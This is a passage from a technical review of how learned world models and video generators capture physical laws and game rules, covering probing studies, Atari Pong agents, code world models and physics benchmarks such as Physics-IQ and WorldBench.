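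They call this behaviour "case-based" because the model imitates the closest training example instead of applying a rule. But a slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a fast ball moving right than to one moving left, so "closest" must mean something else, perhaps similarity between images.

Further tests showed which features determined the match. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests. Comparisons of other pairs of features showed that colour was the most likely to be preserved, followed by size, velocity and shape.

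This order is awkward for safety because velocity often determines whether there will be a collision. Suppose a driving model has seen oncoming cars only at 30 to 50 km/h, and one approaches at 80 km/h. If the model behaves like the ones in these experiments, it may predict that the car will slow to 50 km/h, and the planner may turn across its path. The rollout would look possible to a viewer because cars do slow down.

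*ACWM-Phys* (2026) tests video world models that receive actions, unlike those of Kang and colleagues, and finds a similar pattern. A model predicted rope-pushing and the motion of a simple robot arm almost perfectly within the training range, but its predictions consistently got worse outside that range, especially for deforming contacts, particles and robots with many joints.

### Planets without gravity

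A model can also predict well without having learned the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Newton explained the ellipses with a force law, which he could then apply to other problems.

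Their test, an inductive-bias probe, examines how the model generalises from a few examples. In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each labelling orbits with a different simple function of that state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. They then compared the copies' predictions for pairs of new inputs:

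$$\hat I(x_i,x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[\big(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2\right]$$

Here $\hat m_D$ is the copy trained on dataset $D$. If the model organises orbits by their Newtonian state, each copy should give nearly the same prediction for two inputs in nearly the same state, so $\hat I$ should be close to zero. Instead, the model often gave different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

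They also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet, then summarised its predictions with symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Newton's law makes force proportional to $m_1 m_2/r^2$. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, one of them $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five didn't contain the distance $r$. The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times from a simple predictor with access to the true state, so the task was possible. The strange formulas are best read as a sign that the model's predictions followed no simple law, since the search returns a formula even when it is fitting noise.

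Vafa and colleagues trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, because the planets in the earlier data were so much lighter than their suns that the data may have contained little information about some of the forces. The new model did no better, and the resulting formula had force falling off exponentially with distance.

In the board game Othello, models chose legal moves almost every time, but the probe suggested that they tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. This resembles value equivalence, and whether the lost detail matters depends on what someone later uses the model for. For example, after a spacecraft fires its engine, the ellipse through its past positions no longer predicts its path, but the law of gravity still applies.

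A weakness of this method is that fine-tuning changes the model under test. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that this corrupts physics the model had already learned. If so, a poor force law after fine-tuning might be weak evidence about the original model. The usual alternative is to look for physical quantities in the internal state of the unchanged model, but that also has problems.

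### A conserved quantity that drifts

Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, looked inside DreamerV3, a member of the Dreamer family, after training its world model on video of a swinging pendulum. A frictionless pendulum conserves energy. Bao searched the model's internal state for a quantity $C$ that stays constant during each swing but differs between swings, by minimising

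$$\frac{\text{average variance of } C \text{ within a trajectory}}{\text{total variance of } C}$$

The search never used the pendulum's real angle, speed or energy. In each of three separately trained models, it found a quantity whose correlation with the true energy was between 0.967 and 0.975. These correlations don't show by themselves that the models had learned conservation of energy, because the same search found correlations as high as 0.908 across six untrained networks with random weights. Any internal state that preserves the angle and speed can yield something like energy, whether or not the model uses it.

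Two further tests make the case stronger. Bao trained matching models on a pendulum that loses energy to damping, and the search found no conserved quantity in them. He also let the original models roll forward without new images. The quantity began to drift, although it had stayed almost constant while the models received real frames. At each step, he moved the internal state $z$ part of the way back towards the starting value $C_0$:

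$$z \leftarrow z - \alpha\,\big(C(z)-C_0\big)\,\frac{\nabla C(z)}{\|\nabla C(z)\|^2}$$

The correction reduced the error in 50-step rollouts by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5%. Corrections based on random quantities usually increased the error, with a median increase of 54%. So the models had apparently learned a physical constraint but broken it in their own rollouts. Testing on real frames would miss this fault, which is different from never learning the constraint.

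The effect was small, however, and most of the rollout error remained. In one of the three models, several random corrections worked better than the energy correction, and Bao doesn't know why. The best of them cut the error by 21.9%. He also fitted $C$ on the same trajectories he used to test the correction. The pendulum had no motor and touched nothing, so the experiment doesn't test the correction on systems with actions or collisions.

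Larger models may have a similar gap between internal state and output. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that the internal states of video diffusion models contain a clear signal of whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the videos they generate break the relevant physical law. Bao's untrained networks are a reason for caution here too, since researchers may decode a signal that the model doesn't use.

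### Strong players with weak models of Pong

Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, adds actions and a score. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents that learn with world models, then froze each model and tested it separately. They let an outside controller, trained in the real game, play inside each model. They also trained a new policy from scratch inside each model and scored it in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21.

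| World model | Example of a failure | Original agent's score | New policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | The ball disappears | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | The player's paddle disappears | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | The ball interacts wrongly with the paddle | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | The ball reverses for no reason | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | The game responds wrongly to actions | 18.7 | −21.0 |

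The same models produced rollouts that looked consistent when the original agents were in control. An agent and its model develop together, so the model may be accurate mainly in the situations its own agent creates. These agents also train in repeated cycles of real play and model updates, as Ha and Schmidhuber suggested. The cycles can correct errors, but a new policy in a frozen model doesn't get this correction.

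Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the models partway through training while the agents went on learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, and TWISTER showed a weaker effect. Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no steady trend, so continual correction explains only part of the gap. They trained each agent only once in Pong, but they found the same gap in at least 22 of 26 Atari games for each of the four models they tested more widely.

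Low scores alone don't show that broken physics was to blame. Lu and colleagues suspected that the models learned too little about the ball, which occupies so few pixels that losing it barely changes the average image error. They added a training penalty for errors in the ball's region:

$$L_{\text{ball}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p\in B}(\hat x_p - x_p)^2$$

where $B$ is the set of pixels that show the ball, $|B|$ is their number, and $x_p$ and $\hat x_p$ are the true and predicted values of pixel $p$. If no ball is in view, the penalty is zero. Dividing by the ball's area means that its small size no longer makes it unimportant. In a separate comparison, with all policies learning directly from generated images, the penalty raised average scores by 5.8 to 12.0 points for four of the models. STORM, whose main fault was its response to actions, stayed at −21.

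The best average was still −1.0, and Lu and colleagues chose the penalty strength using the same scores they report, which probably inflates the result a little. Simulus also gained 11.7 points without clear improvement in its rollouts. So fixing the ball helps, but visible violations are only a rough guide to how useful a model will be for training.

### Same picture, different physics

In Pong, the screen shows nearly everything that matters, but in other settings two scenes can look identical and behave differently because a camera can't see friction or mass. Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes around this problem in *Physically Viable World Models*. A ball rolls into a tower of blocks whose density varies, and a robot pushes a free-standing wall on floors with different friction or pours liquids of different viscosity. The appearance or the action stays nearly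 the same while the hidden property changes.

The experiments covered vision-language models, video diffusion models and a latent model that plans robot actions. The vision-language models identified the relevant effects but missed outcomes that depended on a threshold. The video models produced coherent footage in which contacts, fluids or deformations were wrong. The latent model could produce plans that looked reasonable but were physically infeasible.

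A worked example of the wall shows how such thresholds arise. A wall of thickness $w$, pushed at height $h$, starts to slide when the force exceeds $\mu m g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $m$ the wall's mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. It starts to tip when the force exceeds $mgw/2h$. It therefore tips first if

$$\mu > \frac{w}{2h}$$

When a wall 20 cm thick is pushed at a height of 50 cm, the friction coefficient that separates sliding from falling over is 0.2. The wall slides on a floor with a coefficient of 0.15 and falls over on one with 0.3, where it could hit someone. More video of walls that nobody pushes won't help a model distinguish the two floors.

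Thorpe and colleagues call the failure structural because the same observations fit several physical systems. They accept that enough interaction, targeted measurements or prior knowledge can identify the right one. Their argument also applies to any predictor that has only the picture, including a perfect physics engine, so a wrong guess in such a scene isn't always evidence of bad physics. The serious error is to predict a single outcome with confidence, when a good model would give both outcomes some probability. A good planner would push gently first or choose a lower point of contact.

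### More data or built-in physics

One remedy these results support is to cover more of the world in training. Kang and colleagues' models handled new combinations much better when the training data covered more combinations, and they could fill in gaps that the data surrounded. If engineers know that a robot arm will only move at certain speeds with certain loads, they may be able to collect data across that range. But the real world has too many combinations to cover, and in the same experiments more data helped little with cases outside the training range.

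The other remedy is to build physics into the model. Bao gives Hamiltonian networks, introduced in 2019, as an example. Such a network learns an energy function $H(q,p)$ of position $q$ and momentum $p$, and computes motion from it using the equations of classical mechanics:

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

Substituting these into the rate of change of $H$ gives

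$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}-\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}=0$$

The learned energy stays constant whatever the network's weights, apart from errors from finite time steps. But the network may learn the wrong energy function and conserve that instead. The basic form also doesn't suit systems that lose energy, such as a braking car.

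Building correct equations into a model can greatly reduce the data it needs. *Learning Neural Constitutive Laws From Motion Observations for Generalizable PDE Dynamics* (2023) describes a system that keeps known equations of motion and learns only how a material responds to forces. After training on one simulated trajectory of 1,000 particles, it produced realistic results for new speeds and shapes, and for about 30,000 particles. A graph network without the equations failed, although it would probably have done better with much more data.

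Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that much weaker assumptions can be enough. They traced part of the failure in Vafa and colleagues' experiment to how the transformer represented positions. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were neighbours. After training, a linear readout of the bins' internal representations recovered the true coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A model with a distorted map can't compute distances well, and it needs distances to compute gravity. In their tests on simple waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

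Using continuous coordinates removes the need to learn a spatial map, but lets errors build up along a rollout. Liu and colleagues countered this by adding noise to the positions the model sees in training, so that it learns to continue from slightly wrong inputs. With that change, continuous coordinates beat bins at every amount of data they tried. The model fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. They report that when they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

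This is a good argument against reading Vafa and colleagues' result as a limit on transformers in general. A short memory is less convincing as a general remedy, because it works only when recent observations contain everything relevant. Liu and colleagues' idealised orbits all have the same central mass, so two positions are enough to determine the next. If the mass varies, as it did for Vafa and colleagues, a model needs at least one more position to estimate it. For example, a driving model with a memory of two frames would soon have no record of a child who had walked behind a van.

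Some compromises use physics without requiring a particular architecture. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) describes further training of a video generator with rewards for obeying Newtonian constraints, such as constant acceleration. The generator improved on higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps than it had seen in training. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) surveys options ranging from differentiable rigid-body equations to training on video and depth together so that each constrains the other. Thorpe and colleagues propose assembling a model for each question from learned parts and physics solvers, but acknowledge that choosing the parts automatically is unsolved.

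The evidence favours building a law into the model when engineers know it and can measure the quantities in it, and relying on broad training data when they can't write the law down. For example, a driving model could conserve momentum perfectly and still wrongly predict whether a pedestrian will step back onto the kerb.

### From toy worlds to large models

The models in these experiments were small. Bao's had 13.5 million parameters, Vafa and colleagues' main one 109 million, and Kang and colleagues' largest 456 million. They were also trained from scratch on narrow data, which kept the experiments clean but doesn't show what happens when a model has already learned from a huge variety of video. Broad training might help it learn inertia as a general rule, which 3 million videos of one ball did not, or it might just supply many more examples to copy. Zidan and colleagues treat it as an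 open question whether passive video is enough or a model has to interact with the world.

Running the same tests on large models is difficult. *PhysWeep* (2026) tried to test whether pretrained video generators copy the nearest case. With one of them, LTX-Video, 110 attempts to generate pendulums at frequencies outside the chosen range produced only one usable clip. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) had more success probing video models for physical laws, and found that the models learned to reproduce these laws to varying degrees.

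In the toy worlds, whether a prediction was right depended largely on whether the case lay between training examples or beyond them. Kang and colleagues could tell that a ball was too slow for the training range because they had chosen the range. Developers of a model trained on a vast collection of driving footage may not know which applies to a motorcycle at 90 km/h in heavy rain.

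## Games, maps and text worlds with exact rules

In a board game, a street map or a piece of software, a program can check whether each predicted step is legal, without a human judge or any allowance for measurement error. The program also computes the resulting state, so researchers can test whether a model keeps track of the board or has only learned which moves are usually allowed. Chu and colleagues treat the rules of software as a separate family from physical, social and scientific laws. The evidence from these worlds is unusually clear, but it may not fully apply to rules such as traffic law, which have exceptions and need interpretation.

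### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, one direction at a time. They took the start and end points from real rides and generated the routes on a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One training set contained shortest routes, another shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third random walks.

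Nearly 100% of the predicted next turns were legal. The model trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. These results could suggest that it had learned the map.

A model can score well on next-step tests without having learned the map. Suppose a one-way road runs east through 100 junctions, and a model always predicts "continue east". This is legal at every junction except the last, so the model scores 99% on a next-step test. But it doesn't track which junction it is at, and it treats the road as endless. If a 50-step rollout starts at a random junction, it runs off the end of the road half the time. A next-step test can't show whether the model distinguishes junction 40 from junction 60, because both allow a move east. They first differ at the 41st move, which is legal when starting from junction 40 but not from junction 60.

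Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. Let $B(q_1,q_2)$ be the set of shortest sequences that are legal from state $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and let $L_m(s)$ be the continuations that the model accepts after route $s$. If routes $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to those states, the model's distinction recall is

$$\frac{|B(q_1,q_2)\cap(L_m(s_1)\setminus L_m(s_2))|}{|B(q_1,q_2)|}$$

For junctions 40 and 60, the only sequence in $B$ is 41 moves east. The model accepts it from both junctions, so the model's recall is zero. A second measure, compression precision, tests whether the model accepts the same continuations after two routes to the same place.

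The researchers also tested detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one and let the model continue from there.

| Training routes | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
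| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, keeping the intersections in their true places and adding false streets only when a route required them. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have to pass over others. To test whether a few random errors could explain this, the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

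The model with this strange map still handled detours well, so a wrong map does not always cause failure. It was trained on many odd routes, while the other models were trained only on efficient ones. The same thing happened in Othello, where a model trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves, but one trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly. Logs of competent human driving resemble the efficient routes and the championship games, so a planner that tries unusual actions in a model trained on such logs tests it much as the detours did.

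### Language models as text simulators

A text game describes its world in words, while a program tracks the exact state. For *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) collected 76,369 state transitions from 31 small games about everyday and scientific tasks. They gave GPT-4 the current state, an action and, in most conditions, the game's rules, and asked it for the next state. They separated the direct effect of an action, such as a tap turning on, from what then happens by itself, such as a cup in the sink filling with water.

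The table shows GPT-4's best accuracy under any version of the rules and output format.

| What GPT-4 had to predict | State should change | State should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effects of the action | 77.1% | 90.2% |
| Changes that follow by themselves | 49.7% | 93.8% |
| Both in one step | 59.9% | 73.9% |

Without the rules, GPT-4's best accuracy on changes that follow by themselves was 24.4%. Most errors involved properties that require arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature. When GPT-4 had to predict both kinds of change at once, it more often left a property unchanged when it should have changed. This kind of error is dangerous for a planner. For example, if an agent turns on a stove and leaves, a rollout in which the pan stays cold will not predict a fire.

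Wang and colleagues calculate that, at 59.9% accuracy per step, the chance of getting ten steps in a row right is below 1%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that something changes at every step. They measured only single predictions from the true state, so they did not observe how a rollout would go wrong.

*RLVR-World* (2025) trained a language model on the same dataset using reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on examples, this raised accuracy by 34.7 percentage points where nothing should change, but by 8.9 points where something should. An overall average would hide this difference, which matters because planning depends mostly on the changes. GPT-4's scores are out of date now that much stronger models have replaced it, but it still makes sense to report accuracy by type of change.

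### Illegal moves inside MuZero's search

Unlike a text simulator, MuZero plans with hidden states that need not match a real board. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, the game supplies the legal moves for the current position, and the search considers only those as its first move. Deeper in the search, MuZero doesn't filter out illegal moves, but relies on its network having learned to give a low probability to moves that never occurred in training games. The search can also continue past the end of the game. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the model learns to keep predicting the same result.

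In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder to turn MuZero's hidden states back into boards. They examined a search tree for Gomoku, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins, and found a stone placed on an occupied point and moves played after the game had ended. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the model still predicted a win for Black. Predicted results stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. The decoded boards for illegal positions were blurry, which Guei and colleagues interpret as a sign that MuZero was unfamiliar with them, though the decoder was probably unfamiliar with them too.

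These impossible predictions did little harm. Guei and colleagues suggest that the search averages many estimates, some too high and some too low, so the errors partly cancel. Averaging doesn't help when most errors are in the same direction. More search improved play in Go and Gomoku, but in the Atari games Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors accumulated over long rollouts.

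The game environment also gives MuZero a list of legal moves at every turn, so it can't play an illegal one even if its rollouts break the rules. Robots usually lack this protection because nobody can list every safe action in a setting such as a kitchen.

### Rules written as code

Another approach is to have a language model write the rules as a program, called a code world model. The program computes the legal moves, the next state and the result, and an ordinary search algorithm uses it to plan. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a written description of each game and five recorded games of random play. Their system turned every recorded step into tests of the program. When a test failed, the system sent the error message back to Gemini, which revised the code until all the tests passed or the budget ran out. *Generating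 Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) similarly counts a program as correct if it reproduces every recorded transition.

The method produced correct programs for all five games without hidden information, including a newly invented chess variant. For four of the five games with hidden information, the programs passed every test and predicted at least 98% of new transitions correctly. For the fifth, gin rummy, the program still passed only about 80% of its tests after 500 calls to Gemini, which Lehrach and colleagues attribute to the game's complicated scoring.

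In nine of the ten games, planning with the code matched or beat letting Gemini 2.5 Pro choose its own moves. Gin rummy was one of the nine, even though its program was faulty, because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that strong play with such a program depends on the code implementing the game correctly as well as running without errors.

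A world model can pass its tests and still lack a rule that matters in competent play. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) added a tie-break to a small chess variant, giving the win to the player with more pieces if a game reaches 100 turns. The tie-break decides about half of the games between competent planners but only about 2.5% of random games. A program without it can therefore pass every test on random games. Such a program was right about more than 98% of the states its planner visited, but the planner scored 40.4% against one with the true rules, compared with about 50% when both planners had the true rules.

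If a rule affects a fraction $r$ of random games, the probability that it never appears in $N$ test games is

$$(1-r)^N$$

If an event appears in a given game with probability $r = 0.025$, the chance that it never appears in 40 games is about 36%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 180 games. For a hazard that appears in one random run in 10,000, it would take about 46,000 runs.

More data didn't repair the program either. When the tie-break did appear in the test games, all ten programs written from the incomplete rules failed. But the GPT-5 family language models never worked out the missing rule, even from examples chosen to show it. Aguilar Martín concludes that they were translating rules into code instead of inferring them.

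The tie-break was designed to cause this problem. Aguilar Martín tried six other rules, and none was both rare in random play and important in skilled play. In small games with complete written rules, programs that passed the tests were also correct or very nearly correct in the states that planners visited. For noughts and crosses, a check of all 5,478 reachable positions found no error that could affect play.

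Better test games can help. In another specially built game, a faulty program passed 2,000 randomly played games. Replacing one of them with a game played by a skilled reference player exposed the error. But the reference player has to know the true rules, and there may be no such player for a robot in the real world.

### Laws learned from one episode

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) presents OneLife, a system that works without written rules. It explores a survival game with zombies and craftable tools for a single episode, with no rewards. A language model examines each recorded change and writes a small law in code to explain it. Each law has a precondition, which determines when it applies, and an effect, which gives probabilities for one part of the next state. For example, a law might apply when a zombie is nearby and give a high probability to the zombie moving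 towards the player.

Many of these laws are wrong, so OneLife gives each one a weight $\theta_i$ and adjusts the weights to fit the recorded episode. If $\phi_i$ is the probability that law $i$ gives to value $v$ of some property $o$, such as the zombie's position, the combined prediction is

$$p(o=v\mid s,a)\propto\prod_i \phi_i(o=v\mid s,a)^{\theta_i}$$

where the product covers the laws that apply in state $s$ after action $a$. A weight of zero removes a law's influence. But if a law with a positive weight gives an event zero probability, the whole product is zero, and the model rules the event out whatever the other laws predict. A wrong law can therefore hide a hazard completely.

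Khan and colleagues tested OneLife by mixing the true next state with 6 to 10 altered states that broke the game's rules, such as one in which a player made a tool without the required materials. OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 8.5% for a random model and 10.8% for an earlier method of weighting the same kind of laws. It beat the earlier method in 16 of 23 scenarios. Its average ranking score, 0.479, is about what a model would get by always placing the true state second. Khan and colleagues also report that they could identify the better strategies for multi-step tasks from rollouts in the model.

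That is impressive for one episode, and comparing a few strategies may not require an accurate model of every rule. But in about four-fifths of the tests, the model failed to rank the true state above every rule-breaking one. The scenarios covered all the game's main mechanics, some of which may not have appeared in a single episode.

### Where the error goes

Explicit rules can eliminate violations when people know the rules and write them down completely. A neural network might let a bishop jump over a pawn in one rollout out of a thousand, but a chess program with the rules coded in won't. People can also read the code and add a missing rule, which is much harder to do with a network's weights.

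When a model's rules are incomplete or learned from experience, errors in the rules cause systematic errors in its predictions. If a warehouse robot's program has no rule that an overloaded shelf collapses, every rollout will show the shelf standing, and the planner will overload it whenever that saves time. Averaging over more rollouts won't help, because they all use the same program. A monitor that checks predictions against learned rules can have the same gap, particularly if both sets of rules were learned from the same recordings, in which no shelf collapsed.

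## Measuring physical violations in generated video

A program can check whether a predicted chess move is legal, but before it can check a video of a falling ball, someone has to decide what to look for in the pixels. Researchers test large video generators in three ways. Some ask a person or an AI model to judge whether a video looks physically right. Others film a real event, give the generator the start of the footage to continue, and compare its continuation with the real one. The rest track objects in the generated video and test whether their motion fits a physical law.

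Suppose a generator receives a photo of a ball held one metre above the floor and a prompt to drop it. In the generated video, the ball lands after 0.9 seconds, while a real ball would take about 0.45 seconds. A judge may well give the video full marks because the ball falls and bounces. Comparing the video with a recording of a real drop would show the generated ball lagging behind, and measuring its acceleration would give a quarter of the normal rate.

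The methods also catch different errors. A judge or a measurement would probably miss the error in the earlier rollout, where the pedestrian wrongly steps back onto the kerb. Comparing the rollout with a recording of the real pedestrian would reveal it, but only if the car behaved similarly in both.

### Comparison with a recording

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a widely used test of this kind, in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 experiments from three angles and ran each one twice. Of these experiments, 38 involve solid objects, 15 fluids, eight optics, three heat and two magnetism, according to *GEOPHYS* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a method for picking the most plausible video.

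Each video lasts eight seconds. The generator receives either the first three seconds or only the last frame of that segment, and has to produce the remaining five seconds. That frame shows an event about to happen, such as a domino that has tipped but hasn't yet touched the next one.

A program then marks the pixels that change from frame to frame in the real and generated videos. It compares the marked areas by intersection over union, the number of pixels marked in both videos divided by the number marked in either. Three scores use this ratio to compare where things move, where and when they move, and where and how much they move. A fourth score compares pixel values directly. Two takes of a real experiment never match exactly, so a score of 100% means the generated video matches the first take as closely as the second take does.

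*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark, and two of the benchmark's original designers were co-authors. The audit found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos, irrelevant motion in 59, and both faults in 20. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but did not indicate the ball's speed, and in one model's video the ball stopped. Another described a duck sitting still on a table, and the model Wan 2.2 added a hand reaching in.

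They rewrote the prompts, removed the irrelevant motion from the comparison, and changed the formula so that every video counts equally:

$$s_n = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\left(1,\frac{r_n^{\text{MSE}}}{v_n^{\text{MSE}}}\right)+\sum_{M}\min\left(1,\frac{v_n^{M}}{r_n^{M}}\right)\right]$$

Here $M$ runs over the three overlap scores, $v_n$ compares the generated video with the first real take, and $r_n$ compares the second real take with the first. MSE is the mean squared error of the pixel values, and its ratio is inverted because a lower error is better. If the two real takes have an overlap of 0.6 and the generated video has an overlap of 0.3 with the first, that part of the score is 0.5.

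Rädsch and colleagues scored six models with the old and new versions. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.46, meaning that four of the 15 pairs of models changed order. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. Removing irrelevant motion lowered every model's score, and Wan 2.2's the most, so part of its lead came from motion unrelated to the physics under test. OpenAI's Sora 2 gained the most from better prompts, largely because it stopped moving the camera.

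Even with better prompts, several outcomes can be consistent with physical laws. If the photo doesn't show how rough the table is, a ball that stops early may be as plausible as the one in the recording. A generator that receives only one frame also lacks information about how fast anything is moving. The second take shows how much the result varies when the experimenters repeat the same set-up, but not how much it would vary among set-ups that look the same in the photo.

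*WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison for 469 simulated and filmed scenes, such as balls rolling behind pillars, but compares the outlines of objects instead of the moving pixels. On the simulated scenes, a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos-1 had an average overlap of 0.45 over 33 frames but only 0.26 over 121, as expected if errors build up along a rollout. Fifty people also rated videos from the models, and their ratings for quality of motion had a correlation of 0.85 with the overlap.

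### Gravity, friction and viscosity

The second part of WorldBench measures physical constants. Upadhyay and colleagues filmed falling and thrown objects, steel blocks sliding down ramps, and steel balls sinking through thick liquids. A checkerboard in the background lets a program convert pixels into metres. The program tracks the object in the generated continuation and fits a curve to its positions.

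For free fall, the curve gives the acceleration directly. For a block sliding down a ramp of angle $\theta$ with acceleration $a$, the friction coefficient is

$$\mu = \frac{g\sin\theta - a}{g\cos\theta}$$

and for a ball of radius $r$ sinking at a steady speed $v_t$, the viscosity of the liquid is

$$\eta = \frac{2}{9}\cdot\frac{(\rho_s-\rho_f)\,g\,r^2}{v_t}$$

with the ball's density written as $\rho_s$ and the liquid's as $\rho_f$. On the real footage of falling objects, the method gave 9.78 m/s² for gravity, close to the true 9.81.

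The generated videos were much less accurate. The table shows the average acceleration and its standard deviation, in m/s², for scenes that began with simulated footage.

| Model | Dropped objects | Thrown objects |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-1, autoregressive | 10.83 ± 2.93 | 7.41 ± 1.15 |
| Cosmos-2.5 | 10.49 ± 3.93 | 12.54 ± 3.30 |
| Kling 3.0 | 5.84 ± 2.55 | 4.60 ± 3.67 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 1.23 ± 1.17 | 3.12 ± 2.55 |
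| Wan 2.2 | 1.16 ± 2.63 | 0.06 ± 1.03 |
| LTX-2.0 | 0.57 ± 0.35 | 2.79 ± 2.43 |
| CogVideoX | −0.23 ± 2.39 | 0.31 ± 1.63 |

The objects usually followed realistic paths, so a viewer could easily miss the error. But it could mislead a robot's planner that has to decide whether a person can step out from under a tool falling from two metres. The real tool would land in 0.64 seconds, but with Wan 2.2's average acceleration it would take 1.86 seconds, and the rollout would show the person getting clear.

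The Cosmos models received the opening of a video, while the others received a single image. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute the low values partly to the information a single image lacks. A single image also doesn't show whether the clip is in slow motion, and a slow-motion fall follows the right path with too little acceleration. That might explain some of the errors, but a planner that assumes the rollout plays at normal speed would still get the wrong acceleration.

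Even an average near 9.81 is weak evidence that a model has learned gravity. Cosmos-2.5 averaged 10.49 in the simulated scenes but 4.78 in the filmed ones, while the smaller version of Cosmos-2 averaged 4.29 in the simulated scenes and 8.93 in the filmed ones. These numbers don't fit Upadhyay and colleagues' conclusion that models perform similarly on both kinds of scene. The standard deviations were also large, so many individual falls were far too fast or too slow.

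The models ranked glycerine, corn syrup and honey by thickness with close to chance accuracy in most comparisons. They did much better at ranking surfaces with very different friction, such as rubber and plastic.

### World Models' Last Exam in Physics

A checkerboard doesn't help when the whole scene is generated. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure ratios instead. For instance, a ball thrown at 45 degrees rises to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels before returning to its starting height, whatever its speed and however far away the camera is. This let them test optics, fluids, melting, electromagnetism and surface tension as well as mechanics. However, a video in which a ball falls as slowly as it would on the Moon can pass their free-fall test, though it would score badly on WorldBench.

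The benchmark has 40 tasks, each with a starting image and a prompt. Gao and colleagues generated four videos per task with each of eight models, 1,280 in all. For most measurements, they convert the error $e$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+|e|/a}$$

The constant $a$ is the error that halves the score, and it differs from task to task.

In one task, two pendulums swing side by side, one twice as long as the other. The square of a pendulum's period is proportional to its length, so the error is

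$$e = \frac{(T_1/T_2)^2}{L_1/L_2} - 1$$

where $T$ is the period and $L$ the length. Suppose that in a generated video the longer pendulum's period is 1.2 times the shorter one's, when it should be about 1.41 times. Then $(T_1/T_2)^2 = 1.44$ and $L_1/L_2 = 2$, which gives an error of $-0.28$. With $a = 0.20$, the score is about 0.42. (The detailed task description puts the shorter pendulum on top in both ratios. The same video then has an error of 0.39 and a score of 0.34.)

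Gao and colleagues average a task's measurements into a physics score $P$ from 0 to 100. An AI model, Qwen3.6-27B, also gives each video a consistency score $C$ for whether the objects persist and the event is visible. The total is

$$S = 0.15\,C + 0.85\,P$$

if $C$ is at least 80. Otherwise the physics score doesn't count, and the video gets only $0.15\,C$.

Seedance 2.5 did best with an average of 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.89 and Cosmos3-Super with 42.46. CogVideoX1.5 came last with 18.81. Scores varied even more between tasks.

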